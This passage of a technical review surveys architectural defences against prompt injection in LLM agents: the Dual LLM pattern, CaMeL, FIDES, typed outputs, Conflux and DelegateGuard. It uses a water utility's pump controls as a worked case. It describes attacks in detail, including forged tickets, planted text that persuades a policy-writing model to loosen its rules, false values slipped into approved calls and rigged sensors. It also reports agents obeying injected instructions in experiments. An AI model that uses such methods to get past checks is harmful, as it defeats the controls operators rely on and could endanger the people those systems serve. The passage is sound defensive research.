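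A fixed plan isn't enough when the agent has to process outside text along the way. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. The controller carries out the tool calls and passes material between the models.

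Suppose a user requests a summary of his latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then instructs the controller to have VAR1 summarized. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the output as VAR2 and, when the privileged model instructs it to, displays VAR2 to the user. The privileged model refers to the email and the summary by name, and the text of neither enters its context.

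In Willison's design, planted text cannot make the agent call a new tool, because the only model that can request calls never receives that text. This depends on the user's own request being trustworthy and on no free text passing from the model that reads untrusted content to the model that requests calls. Willison points out that an attacker might persuade the user to paste hostile text into the request, and he worried that a developer adding a feature later would let free text through by mistake. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it is harder to build and less pleasant to use than an ordinary assistant.

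The pattern also has a flaw that Willison hadn't noticed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the notes of their last meeting. The planner correctly requests the address from the reader. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead, and the planner then sends the document there. The plan is still what the user wanted, but the attacker has changed one value in it. The attack resembles those in the small programs for which Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities don't help.

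### CaMeL: a program, tagged values and a check at each call

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this flaw. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, has a reader find the address, and sends the reminder there.
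2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to the reader, a model without tools. The reader must answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may see it. It also tracks which values it derived from which others, so the address counts as coming from the email.
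5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. Fetching email is always allowed. Sending email is allowed if the recipient's address is a trusted one, and otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

The tags that CaMeL calls capabilities record facts about values, which a policy can use to restrict where the values go. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, these tags grant no rights.

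The guarantee has two parts, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe as control-flow integrity and policy compliance. Outside text cannot change the sequence of steps that the planner derived from the user's request, and no call runs unless the policy allows it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and similar designs assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools themselves are trustworthy. CaMeL would therefore not protect a user who installed a malicious tool.

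Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges, in a passage that Willison quotes, that this is a burden and that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Users who are asked too many questions will start approving everything. Secondary reports say that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. If that is right, the loss on this benchmark is modest, but the benchmark doesn't measure the work of writing policies for a real organisation.

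### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

Microsoft's FIDES applies information-flow control, a security technique that dates from the 1970s. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who may read both may read the result:

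$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

The software checks two rules before a tool call. It allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and the values in it come from trusted data. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it. An operator can relax the first rule for particular fields. For example, a policy might require the recipient to come from trusted data but allow the body to include text from a web search.

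An ordinary agent under these rules soon becomes useless, because once it reads one untrusted email, the software treats everything it does afterwards as influenced by that email and blocks every consequential call. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted values with variable names, as in Willison's pattern, while leaving trusted values visible. The planner might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its subject. It can ask a quarantined model to process the hidden values. If it reads one directly, the software lowers the label of everything that follows.

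Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of the agent's data that agree on everything public, written $d_1 =_L d_2$, and let $g$ be the effect on the data of a particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

In words, if the agent takes the same steps, changing the secret data can't change anything an outsider sees. But the secret data may affect which steps the agent takes. If an agent emails a contractor only when a confidential budget has money left, the contractor learns something about the budget by receiving an email. Costa and colleagues accept this leak, because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every outgoing call once the agent has read anything secret.

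Explicit secrecy concerns leaks, so it matters less to the water utility than the rule on consequential actions. That rule works only if the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mostly with GPT-4o. After checking the successful attacks by hand, they counted 152 that worked against an unprotected agent and none that worked against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks worked, so hiding the values was not enough. The labels may have made it easier to block every attack, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator has no list of future attacks to work from. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how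 often operators would label fields correctly.

The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The last column is the unweighted average of the four environments.

| Design | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
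| Labels, policies and hidden values, no reader | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% | 46% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent. This compares the second and last rows, where both agents are subject to policy checks. FIDES's completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's, and about 24 of those points are lost even with the policies off. One reason is that GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A better model should recover some of this loss, and OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks.

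A better model won't recover the rest, because in some tasks the agent's actions have to depend on outside text. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks this way. In many of them, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these tasks, as its policy requires, because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. The utility's tickets, which the controller wants the agent to act on, pose the same difficulty.

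### Letting only narrow answers through

One way to recover some of these tasks is to let the reader pass the planner a very small amount of information. Willison already allowed the quarantined model to choose from a fixed set of categories. Costa and colleagues include yes-or-no answers and short lists in their design, arguing that a single bit is unlikely to carry an attack, but left them out of their experiments. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built and tested three agents on this principle.

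In this design, the reader may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has checked, either singly or in lists of limited length. It may return free text only as a hidden variable that the planner can't read. Even if an attacker completely controls the reader, nothing that reaches the planner can contain an instruction.

A shopping agent, for example, has to judge products partly by customer reviews, which anyone can write. The reader turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. Each review can contribute one of 121 combinations of scores, which is less than 7 bits of information. A single hostile review will barely move a median, but someone who writes most of the reviews can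 set it to any score.

The second agent arranges meetings by email, and its reader returns a list of time slots. The third fixes bugs described in public reports, and its reader returns a bug category and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. Another model sees only this output and writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report then picks one by number.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
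|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not reduce successes on the first two jobs, but it cut them by about a third on the last. A time slot contains nearly everything the scheduling agent needs from an email, but a bug report often includes details that a category and some line numbers can't convey. Jacob and colleagues note that the schema for the bug fixer took a lot of testing to get right, and a utility would have to do similar work for its tickets. Perhaps the reader could return a district, a type of fault and a severity from 1 to 5.

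The zeros in the last column follow from the design and would probably survive adaptive attacks of the same kind. The three attacks in the experiment were simple fixed texts, so the results are weaker evidence than the argument from the design. But a whole number with no upper bound could encode a long message, so a careful developer would restrict the range. Jacob and colleagues also exclude attacks that mislead the agent with false information, so their claim that the bug fixer's patch is "guaranteed to be safe" is too strong. A hostile report can't make the agent follow an instruction to add a back door, but it can direct the agent to a sound security check and classify it as a bug.

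### Conflux: everyone who influenced an action must have permission

CaMeL and FIDES need policies written for each tool. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt base *Conflux* on something most organisations already have, an access-control system that records who may do what. *Conflux* keeps a record of every principal whose information has reached the agent. Let $D$ be the set of principals recorded as influencing an action $a$, and let $P(u, a)$ mean that principal $u$ currently has permission to take it. *Conflux* permits the action only if $D$ is known and not empty and

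$$\forall u \in D:\; P(u, a)$$

In an example from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in Ben's report. The update passes *Conflux*'s test if both Ava and Ben may update customer records. This test is a precise form of the privilege drop, extended to several people. Unlike CaMeL, it lets outside text influence anything, including which tool the agent calls. Every action must pass the test, and further checks on reading, disclosure, consent and specific values can still refuse an action that passes.

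Reading another person's document can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so the order of work matters. Suppose a task needs one action that only Ava may take and another that only Ben may take. An agent that reads both their documents first can take neither action. It can complete the task if it reads Ava's document and takes her action before doing the same for Ben, or if it handles each document in a separate branch. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that no sound rule using the same record and permissions could allow more than theirs does. An operator who finds *Conflux* too strict must therefore record influence more precisely or change somebody's permissions.

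The main theorem is that, under five assumptions, no action the agent takes escalates privilege. An action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacked permission to take it. The table shows what the assumptions would mean for the utility.

| Assumption | What the utility would need |
|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Every set-point change goes through *Conflux*, with no other route from the agent to the pumps |
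| Accurate provenance | The record names everyone whose input affected the agent, including anyone who controls which tickets reach it |
| Conformance | The installed software applies the rule as written |
| Binding | The change that reaches the pump is the one *Conflux* checked, under permissions that are still current |
| Known context | No ticket the agent has read has an unknown author |

Reading a document adds its authors to the record, and nothing the agent does removes them, so when the agent acts, the record contains everyone who influenced the action. The rule has checked each of them, and the action that takes effect is the one the rule checked, so everyone who influenced it had permission. The theorem holds however badly the model behaves, a guarantee that no classifier or training method can provide.

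Most of the difficulty is in the second assumption, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call the most contestable. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only her as the author, the rule allows actions that the attacker caused. At the utility, this could happen whenever a clerk pastes a phone message into a ticket. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also describe a gateway that passes on one person's honest message and suppresses another's. The record names the author of the delivered message but not whoever controls the gateway, even though the suppression changed what the agent did, so the theorem doesn't apply.

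The permission check is also coarse. It tests whether someone may change set-points, but not whether the new value is safe. The theorem doesn't cover messages, so it doesn't guarantee protection against the kind of data theft that EchoLeak demonstrated.

*Conflux* acknowledges that its experimental evidence is thin. The AgentDojo runs used small language models and were read-only, so the agent never attempted an action that the rule might have needed to block. The runs therefore don't show whether the defence works in practice or how much useful work it prevents. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also exhaustively checked small models of the system and found no violations when the rule was applied correctly. The model they checked with automated solvers had one principal, one action and one permission.

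A simulation without a language model measured one of the drawbacks. It compared three ways of keeping the record on 208 tasks that the agent could complete securely and 48 cases in which a careless rule would let somebody exceed their authority.

| Who the record names | Secure tasks completed | Violations, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 208 | 48 |
| Everyone who could have written the material | 173 | 0 |
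| Everyone who did write it | 208 | 0 |

Naming everyone who could have contributed reduced the number of secure tasks by 35, or 17%. An organisation would face this loss if its shared files didn't log who edited them. The utility could avoid most of it by having the ticket system log each edit under the editor's own account. But these figures leave out any work that a real model would fail to do under the rule, so the full loss is unknown.

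### The forged ticket

The forged engineering notice from the public leak form, which gives a new target pressure for the hill district, is a useful test of both CaMeL and *Conflux*. As before, the duty controller has told the agent to deal with the night's tickets.

Under CaMeL, the planning model sees the controller's request but not the tickets, so it has to write a program that can handle any ticket that might arrive. A sensible program would have the reader sort each ticket into one of a few types. For a leak, it might add a comment asking for a crew. For a pressure change, it would have the reader extract the pump and the value, then pass both to the set-point tool. Suppose the forgery fools the reader, which returns the hill pump and the attacker's value. The interpreter has tagged both as coming from the public form. If the utility's policy accepts set-points only from control engineers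 and duty controllers, the check before the tool call fails, and the interpreter either refuses the call or asks the controller, who has to spot the forgery himself.

CaMeL stops the ticket only because the utility wrote that policy. The policy must also cover what determines whether a call happens, as well as the values in it. Suppose the program has a fixed response to reports of low pressure, such as raising the nearest pump by a set amount. A false report would then decide whether the call happens without supplying any number in it, and a check of only the numbers' sources would allow the call. To catch it, the interpreter has to treat everything inside a branch as influenced by whatever decided the branch. In FIDES, a call inherits the label of everything the planner has seen, and the provenance assumption in *Conflux* explicitly includes inputs that select a branch.

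Under *Conflux*, one model can read the ticket and act, so nobody has to predict types of ticket. By the time the agent proposes the new set-point, the record lists both the duty controller and a member of the public. The controller may change set-points but the public may not, so *Conflux* blocks the change, whether or not anyone recognises the notice as a forgery. If the form doesn't identify its users, the author is unknown and *Conflux* blocks the change for that reason.

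The two designs differ most when the person giving the orders lacks permission.

| Where the new set-point comes from | CaMeL with the policy above | *Conflux* |
|---|---|---|
| The duty controller types it | Allows | Allows |
| An engineer posts it from his own account | Allows | Allows |
| A field technician types it as a request to the agent | Allows, unless the policy distinguishes between users | Refuses |
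| A ticket from the public form contains it | Refuses or asks | Refuses |

The third row covers the overreaching user. CaMeL treats the user as trusted and was not designed to stop him, so the utility would need an ordinary check on his login. *Conflux* treats the user as another principal. Neither design helps if the forger gets into an engineer's account, because the record is then wrong.

The last row also applies to honest tickets. If a resident correctly reports a burst main, *Conflux* still blocks the agent from adjusting the pump. The controller can't fix this by clicking an approval button, because consent never adds permission in *Conflux*. He would have to enter the change as his own request, in a run that hasn't read the ticket. The agent should also handle each ticket in a separate branch, because one public ticket in a shared run would block every later set-point change, including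 those the controller asked for.

Pressure readings are a bigger problem for *Conflux*. A strict record would name the contractors who calibrate the sensors, and they aren't allowed to change set-points. The rule would then stop the agent from adjusting pumps in response to readings, which is its main job. The utility could decide that calibrated readings count as its own, but it would then be trusting the contractors to calibrate honestly.

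### Several agents

The *Conflux* theorem doesn't cover agents that hand work to each other, because the paper specifies delegation but the running system doesn't enable it. *DelegateGuard* is designed for this case. Software outside the models turns the user's request into a grant, which lists its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may pass authority on. The holder receives an unforgeable identifier tied to the grant, which is close to a capability in Hardy's sense. An agent that delegates work can pass on only a narrower grant than its own. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, so an agent that wakes up after the user has cancelled the task can't continue it.

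In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent hands the formatting to a second agent. The second agent's grant covers the confidential clauses but allows only one destination, the reply to the user. A clause planted in the contract tells the second agent to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. If the agent tries, the check blocks it because the grant doesn't allow that address. This design goes further than the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* because the check also covers what kind of data the agent is moving and for what purpose.

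*DelegateGuard* guarantees that every executed transfer traces back through an unbroken chain of active, narrowing grants to one the user authorized. This assumes that every transfer passes through the check, the systems supplying the data label it correctly, and the software creates a suitably narrow first grant. If the first grant is too broad, *DelegateGuard* enforces that broad grant.

In the experiments, one open model tried to carry out the attacker's aim in 42 of 45 attack cases and another in 44, and the software blocked every attempt. This illustrates why the check has to be outside the model. In a separate test of 90 longer conversations, the leak rate fell from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

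The paper proves that a check can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders if the check ignores the content and quantity of data. This makes the remaining leaks less surprising. One of the benchmark's tasks is to review code that contains an undisclosed security flaw and post a comment in the code repository. The agent needs permission to post there, and that permission can't limit how much of the flaw the comment reveals.

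## What privilege separation cannot fix

A check outside the model can refuse any action that breaks a rule, however persuasive the text that prompted it. It cannot prevent harm that the rules allow, such as a code comment that reveals too much on a page where the agent may post. This limit is explicit in the proofs. In practice, it is still unclear how much harm the rules of a usable system allow and how easily an attacker who knows those rules can cause it. Researchers have only recently begun to test either question.

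### An adaptive attack on a check outside the model

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares seven designs that enforce a policy outside the model. They include CaMeL, FIDES and Willison's two-model pattern. The other four are Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about tools and values; Conseca, which writes a policy for each task from trusted material; RTBAS, which tracks labels but leaves some judgements to a language model; and FORGE, which checks actions against formal rules.

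The seven designs were classified under eight headings, including whether ordinary code makes the decision, whether the design stops leaks as well as harmful actions, what it costs, and whether an operator can add it to an existing agent. According to their designers, all seven cover harmful actions, but only CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS fully cover leaks. An operator can add Progent or FORGE without altering the agent, but must rebuild it to use CaMeL or FIDES.

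Most reported results for these designs come from fixed collections of attacks. Model-side defences also looked strong on such collections until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked Progent, the only design they tested. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

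Progent enforces its rules with ordinary code, but a language model writes those rules and, by default, may loosen them after reading what the tools return. The attack targeted that model with planted text that described the attacker's action as a routine, already authorized step that the task required, to get the model to add it to the permitted actions. The agent and the rule-writer both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. All three runs of the study combined eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every injection task.

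| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding, bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks succeeding, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks succeeding, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks succeeding, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average. It did better on the banking tasks, but only by about one success in a run of 72 cases. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the action sound routine to the rule-writer also made the command less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. If so, the low success rate is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The office results are uninformative because the small model did not follow the planted text there even without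 protection.

Progent also made the agent less useful and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Its developers had reported that adaptive attacks on agents running GPT-4o succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, so the two studies agree. But both mainly tested whether an attacker could get the rule-writer to widen the rules. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that uses only tools the agent is already allowed to use, and they name this as the next experiment.

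### Harm that fits inside the task

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) have since run a similar experiment in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In their benchmark, the attacker changes the outcome of the agent's existing task instead of giving it a new one. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which supports $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains text meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent needs the refund tool for its job, and the buyer is the right person to receive the money.

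The benchmark has 90 such cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. For each case, the team wrote up to six kinds of planted text with the same harmful aim. Some were direct instructions to the agent. Others contained an invented refund rule, a claim that a smaller refund would trigger a chargeback, a claim that the system could not process a lower amount, a reinterpretation of the figure in the record, or a false total. The table gives averages for five models.

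| Defence | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS, which looks for trustworthy evidence for each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT's filter, which removes suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT's filter plus checks on the agent's plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent, which had cut attacks sixfold in the other study, barely reduced them here. The models and attacks differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the way tampered calls work explains the gap. A tampered call uses a tool that the task needs, and its values have to come from material the agent reads along the way. Progent blocked 5 of GLM-5's 64 tampered calls and 3 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 52. All eight blocks came from checks on a value, and none came from checks on which tool the agent was using.

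CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, and an agent that rarely finishes its work rarely reaches the step an attacker wants to change. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies for their environments, and people who knew the tasks better might write policies that let it complete more of them. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds injection tests out of existing agent benchmarks, recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL and also attributes this partly to limits in how it integrated CaMeL.

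Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require this, and each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. Designs that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL and DRIFT, were much less useful on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. The water utility's overnight tickets are more like AgentDyn's tasks, because the agent can't know what a ticket requires until it has read it.

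### False values on an approved path

A check on values can fail when nobody knows the right value in advance. *MetaPI* describes a defence that keeps a checklist of the values it expects in each call. If a value is known only at run time, the checklist can record which file it should come from, but the defence doesn't check the value itself. An attacker who can write to that file can then supply a value, such as the recipient, and the call passes.

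Filtering the text first helps less against false statements than against commands. DRIFT's filter cut the success rate of text that told the agent what to do from 15.0% to 2.4%, but text that misstated the current situation still worked in 12.1% of cases, and text that misinterpreted a figure in 9.5%. On the two models that Zhang and colleagues studied closely, the filter completely removed about four-fifths of the commands but only about a third of the false statements, which read like ordinary business data.

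Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether a source has the authority to settle the decision it is trying to influence. A buyer has no authority over refund policy, so software could refuse a refund amount that came from the buyer's evidence, however that evidence was worded. This is a good rule for cases like theirs, where the user has named a better source. They treat a false claim from a source that does have authority as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. A false reading from the utility's pressure sensor is a claim of this kind. The utility chose the sensor to report the pressure, so the agent is right to trust it over a ticket, and a contractor who tampers with it benefits from that trust.

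### Records that are wrong or incomplete

Ordinary software and people assign the labels and compile the lists of authors, and both make mistakes. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specifies how provenance is assigned, and they expect deployments to fail there. They report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. If the utility connected a new contractor's ticket system and forgot to label it, the contractor's words would be trusted as much as an engineer's. *Conflux* instead blocks any action influenced by an unknown author. A forgotten label is then safer and easier to notice, because the agent stops working.

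Software that sees only tool calls and their results also can't follow what happens inside the model. The model may read a stranger's number, reason about it and put a different number in its next call, and comparing the two texts won't reveal the connection. *Conflux* therefore assumes that everything the model has read influenced everything it does next. That assumption is sound but blocks a lot of legitimate work, so the utility has to choose between a record that misses some influence and one that overstates it.

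People can lose provenance too. Under *Conflux*, the duty controller can make a set-point change requested in a public ticket only by typing it himself, in a run that hasn't read the ticket. If the ticket is a forged engineering notice and he believes it, the record names only him, and the software allows the call. The theorem still holds, because Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define an input as something the model receives, and the model never received the ticket. The controller has become the confused deputy, because he passed a stranger's number to the pump.

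Some leaks use no recorded path. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two against its own system. One relies on an error that the attacker triggers, and anyone who can see whether the error occurred learns something about the private data, although no message contained it. Such leaks matter more for an agent that handles confidential contracts than for one that runs pumps.

### Rules that allow too much

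The existing permissions that *Conflux* relies on suit people. The utility lets controllers set any pump to any value in its range because they know which district they are dealing with and would have to explain a strange choice afterwards. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that their theorem doesn't establish whether the permissions express what the organisation wants. They say that testing a model, checking the design of a defence and auditing a policy answer different questions, and none can replace another. An audit also has to check whether the agent can still do its job, which requires a description of the job and a decision about how many wrongful refusals the organisation will accept.

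Writing narrower rules by hand is slow, and more tools mean more work. Li and colleagues gave agents an average of 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and Progent's usefulness dropped sharply because accurate access rules were hard to assign across the larger set. Operators therefore have good reason to let a model write the rules. But if that model also revises them after reading tool results, strangers can try to persuade it, as Narisetty and colleagues did. Letting the model only tighten the rules would prevent this, but would also block any legitimate step that the agent discovers late. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate avoids the problem by banning all model output from the policy, so people must write the rules themselves.

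Agents that administer servers often have a single tool, a command line, that can do almost anything. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the agents read files, install packages and contact outside services through the same command tool, so a list of permitted tools would have one entry. The paper's adaptations of Progent and of a CaMeL-style control did not measurably reduce attacks. Nguyen and colleagues limit this finding to their own versions, so it is weak evidence about the original designs. But it suggests that much work remains when someone adapts a design made for separate, well-described tools to a general-purpose command line.

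### Approvals that become routine

When no rule can settle a case, the decision usually goes to a person, as in CaMeL and RTBAS. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests tend to stop examining them. They did not measure it, but propose that future tests count how often each defence requires approval.

When attacks are rare, even a conscientious person can become discouraged from checking every request carefully. Suppose the utility's agent asks the duty controller to approve 60 changes a night, and an attacker is behind one of them each year. A controller who approves everything without looking will be right 21,899 times out of 21,900. Almost every careful check will seem unnecessary, and he has other work to do. To keep approvals meaningful, an operator has to keep them rare, which requires rules good enough to settle most cases automatically.

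Lan and colleagues also argue that approving every network request doesn't scale, and that a chain of redirects can hide the final destination behind addresses that look legitimate. In 95% of the successful attacks in their experiments, the agent's final answer looked harmless because the damage occurred in the tool calls, so a supervisor who reviewed only the answers would have missed the attack.

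A careful approver can also be deceived by the evidence that deceived the agent. If the agent asks to lower the hill pump because the pressure reading is too high, the approver will check the reading and find that it is too high. His approval adds protection only if he also sees something the attacker couldn't have falsified, such as the flow at the next pumping station.

### A pump that may run between 3 and 5 bar

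According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deepest open problem in this area is tasks in which untrusted data has to drive a consequential action. Nearly all of the water utility agent's tasks are of this kind, because it adjusts pumps based on readings that contractors can influence and tickets that anyone can write.

Suppose the hill district's pump normally runs at 4 bar. The engineers let the agent choose any set-point from 3 to 5 bar, and software outside the model rejects any other value. They set the ceiling at 5 because the old mains can withstand it, and the floor at 3 because repair crews sometimes need the pressure that low for an hour or two.

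The limit works well against an extreme command. If a forged notice persuades the agent to request 9 bar, the software rejects the request, however convincing the notice is. The engineers don't need to know anything about the model to state the worst pressure the agent can set.

Now suppose the contractor makes a sensor read too high. The agent lowers the set-point, the false reading stays high, and the agent lowers it again until it reaches 3 bar, where it stays until morning. Every call used the right tool and account and a permitted value. Water loses about 1 bar for every 10.2 metres it climbs, so, ignoring friction, the pressure at a tap $h$ metres above the pump is

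$$p_{\text{tap}} = p_{\text{pump}} - \frac{h}{10.2}$$

A ground-floor tap 25 metres above the pump normally gets about 1.5 bar. When the pump runs at 3 bar, that tap gets 0.55 bar, and a top-floor tap 6 metres higher gets no water. That is tolerable during a short repair but not all night, and it would be dangerous if a house on the hill caught fire.

The limit therefore restricts how bad each hour can be, but not how many such hours there are. If $h_{\max}$ is the greatest harm per hour that any permitted set-point can do, and $T$ is the time until somebody corrects it, the total harm $H$ satisfies

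$$H \le h_{\max}\,T$$

The engineers can reduce $h_{\max}$ by narrowing the range, but a range of 3.8 to 4.2 bar would prevent the agent from helping the repair crews or responding properly to a burst. A rule based only on the set-point can't distinguish 3 bar needed by a crew from 3 bar prompted by a rigged sensor. That requires information about the circumstances. For example, the software could allow set-points below 3.5 bar only while an engineer has a repair order open for that main. The table compares this rule with the plain limit and with the strictest reading of *Conflux*, under which everyone who can influence a reading or ticket must have permission to change pumps.

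| Event | Strict rule on influence | Limit of 3 to 5 bar | Limit, with a repair order needed below 3.5 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged notice asks for 9 bar | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| A rigged sensor reads too high | The agent can't change the pump | 3 bar all night | 3.5 bar all night |
| A crew needs 3 bar for a repair | The controller must make the change himself | The agent can make it | The agent can make it once the order is open |
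| A main really bursts and pressure falls | The agent can't respond | The agent can raise the set-point to 5 bar | The agent can raise the set-point to 5 bar |
| A main bursts but a rigged sensor reads normal | The agent does nothing | The agent does nothing | The agent does nothing |

No design that works by checking calls can prevent the harm in the last row, because the agent causes it by leaving the pump alone and there is no call to refuse. Only a second source of evidence would help, such as the flow meter or a dozen tickets about dry taps that prompt a person to go and look. Smart meters served this purpose in Xia's grid experiment, and they helped a great deal but did not stop every attack.

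A shorter $T$ would also help. The software could raise an alarm after two hours below 3.5 bar and return the pump to 4 bar unless someone confirms the change. The attacker could still lower the pressure for two hours a night, or keep it at 3.5 bar, and crews on long repairs would have to confirm the change. The engineers might well accept both the remaining risk and the extra step.

### Whether a language model should have the job

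David C of the NCSC advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected it. It took about a decade of break-ins to bring better defaults. He warns that a similar wave may follow if developers build language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

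Designers of separated systems start from the problem that refusing actions can leave tasks undone. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt observe that a defence that blocks every action prevents all escalation but completes no task, while allowing everything gets every task done but also lets through any attack the permissions allow. A usable defence "must restrict authority without discarding the task". If the software caps the damage at a level the operator can absorb, the operator can keep a useful agent without trusting the model. A marketplace already budgets for some fraudulent refunds, and it can budget in the same way for an agent that occasionally pays $175 too much under a firm limit.

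The two positions are closer than they sound. David C recommends safeguards made of ordinary code that constrain what the system can do, and cites the CaMeL paper as early work on them. The designers don't claim to remove all risk. The remaining dispute is whether the worst outcome within the limits is tolerable, which depends on the job. It probably is for the refund agent. For the pump, it depends on who lives on the hill and whether anyone would notice by midnight. If the same agent also set the chlorine dose, a false reading could leave the water under-treated at a dose within the permitted range, and few utilities should accept that.

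Removing the language model solves only part of the utility's problem. A conventional controller can't obey a forged notice, because it doesn't read notices, but it would also lower the pressure if it relied on the rigged sensor. The case for removing the model is therefore stronger for handling tickets than for interpreting sensor readings. One sensible division would leave the pumps to a conventional controller with independent sensors, and use the model to sort tickets and draft requests for the duty controller.

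Even with this division, a model with no access to the pumps can pass on a false report that persuades the controller. CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes attacks whose result is only text, such as a misleading summary, and Narisetty and colleagues expect these to matter more as people act on more of what agents write. The controller is slower than software, though, and can telephone the engineer, so the utility would gain a real safeguard as long as he doesn't come to treat the drafts as routine.

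### What official guidance asks of operators

The most detailed official advice for this kind of agent is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies, including the NCSC. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance lists prompt injection as a risk but is mostly about reliability and safety, and it is voluntary.

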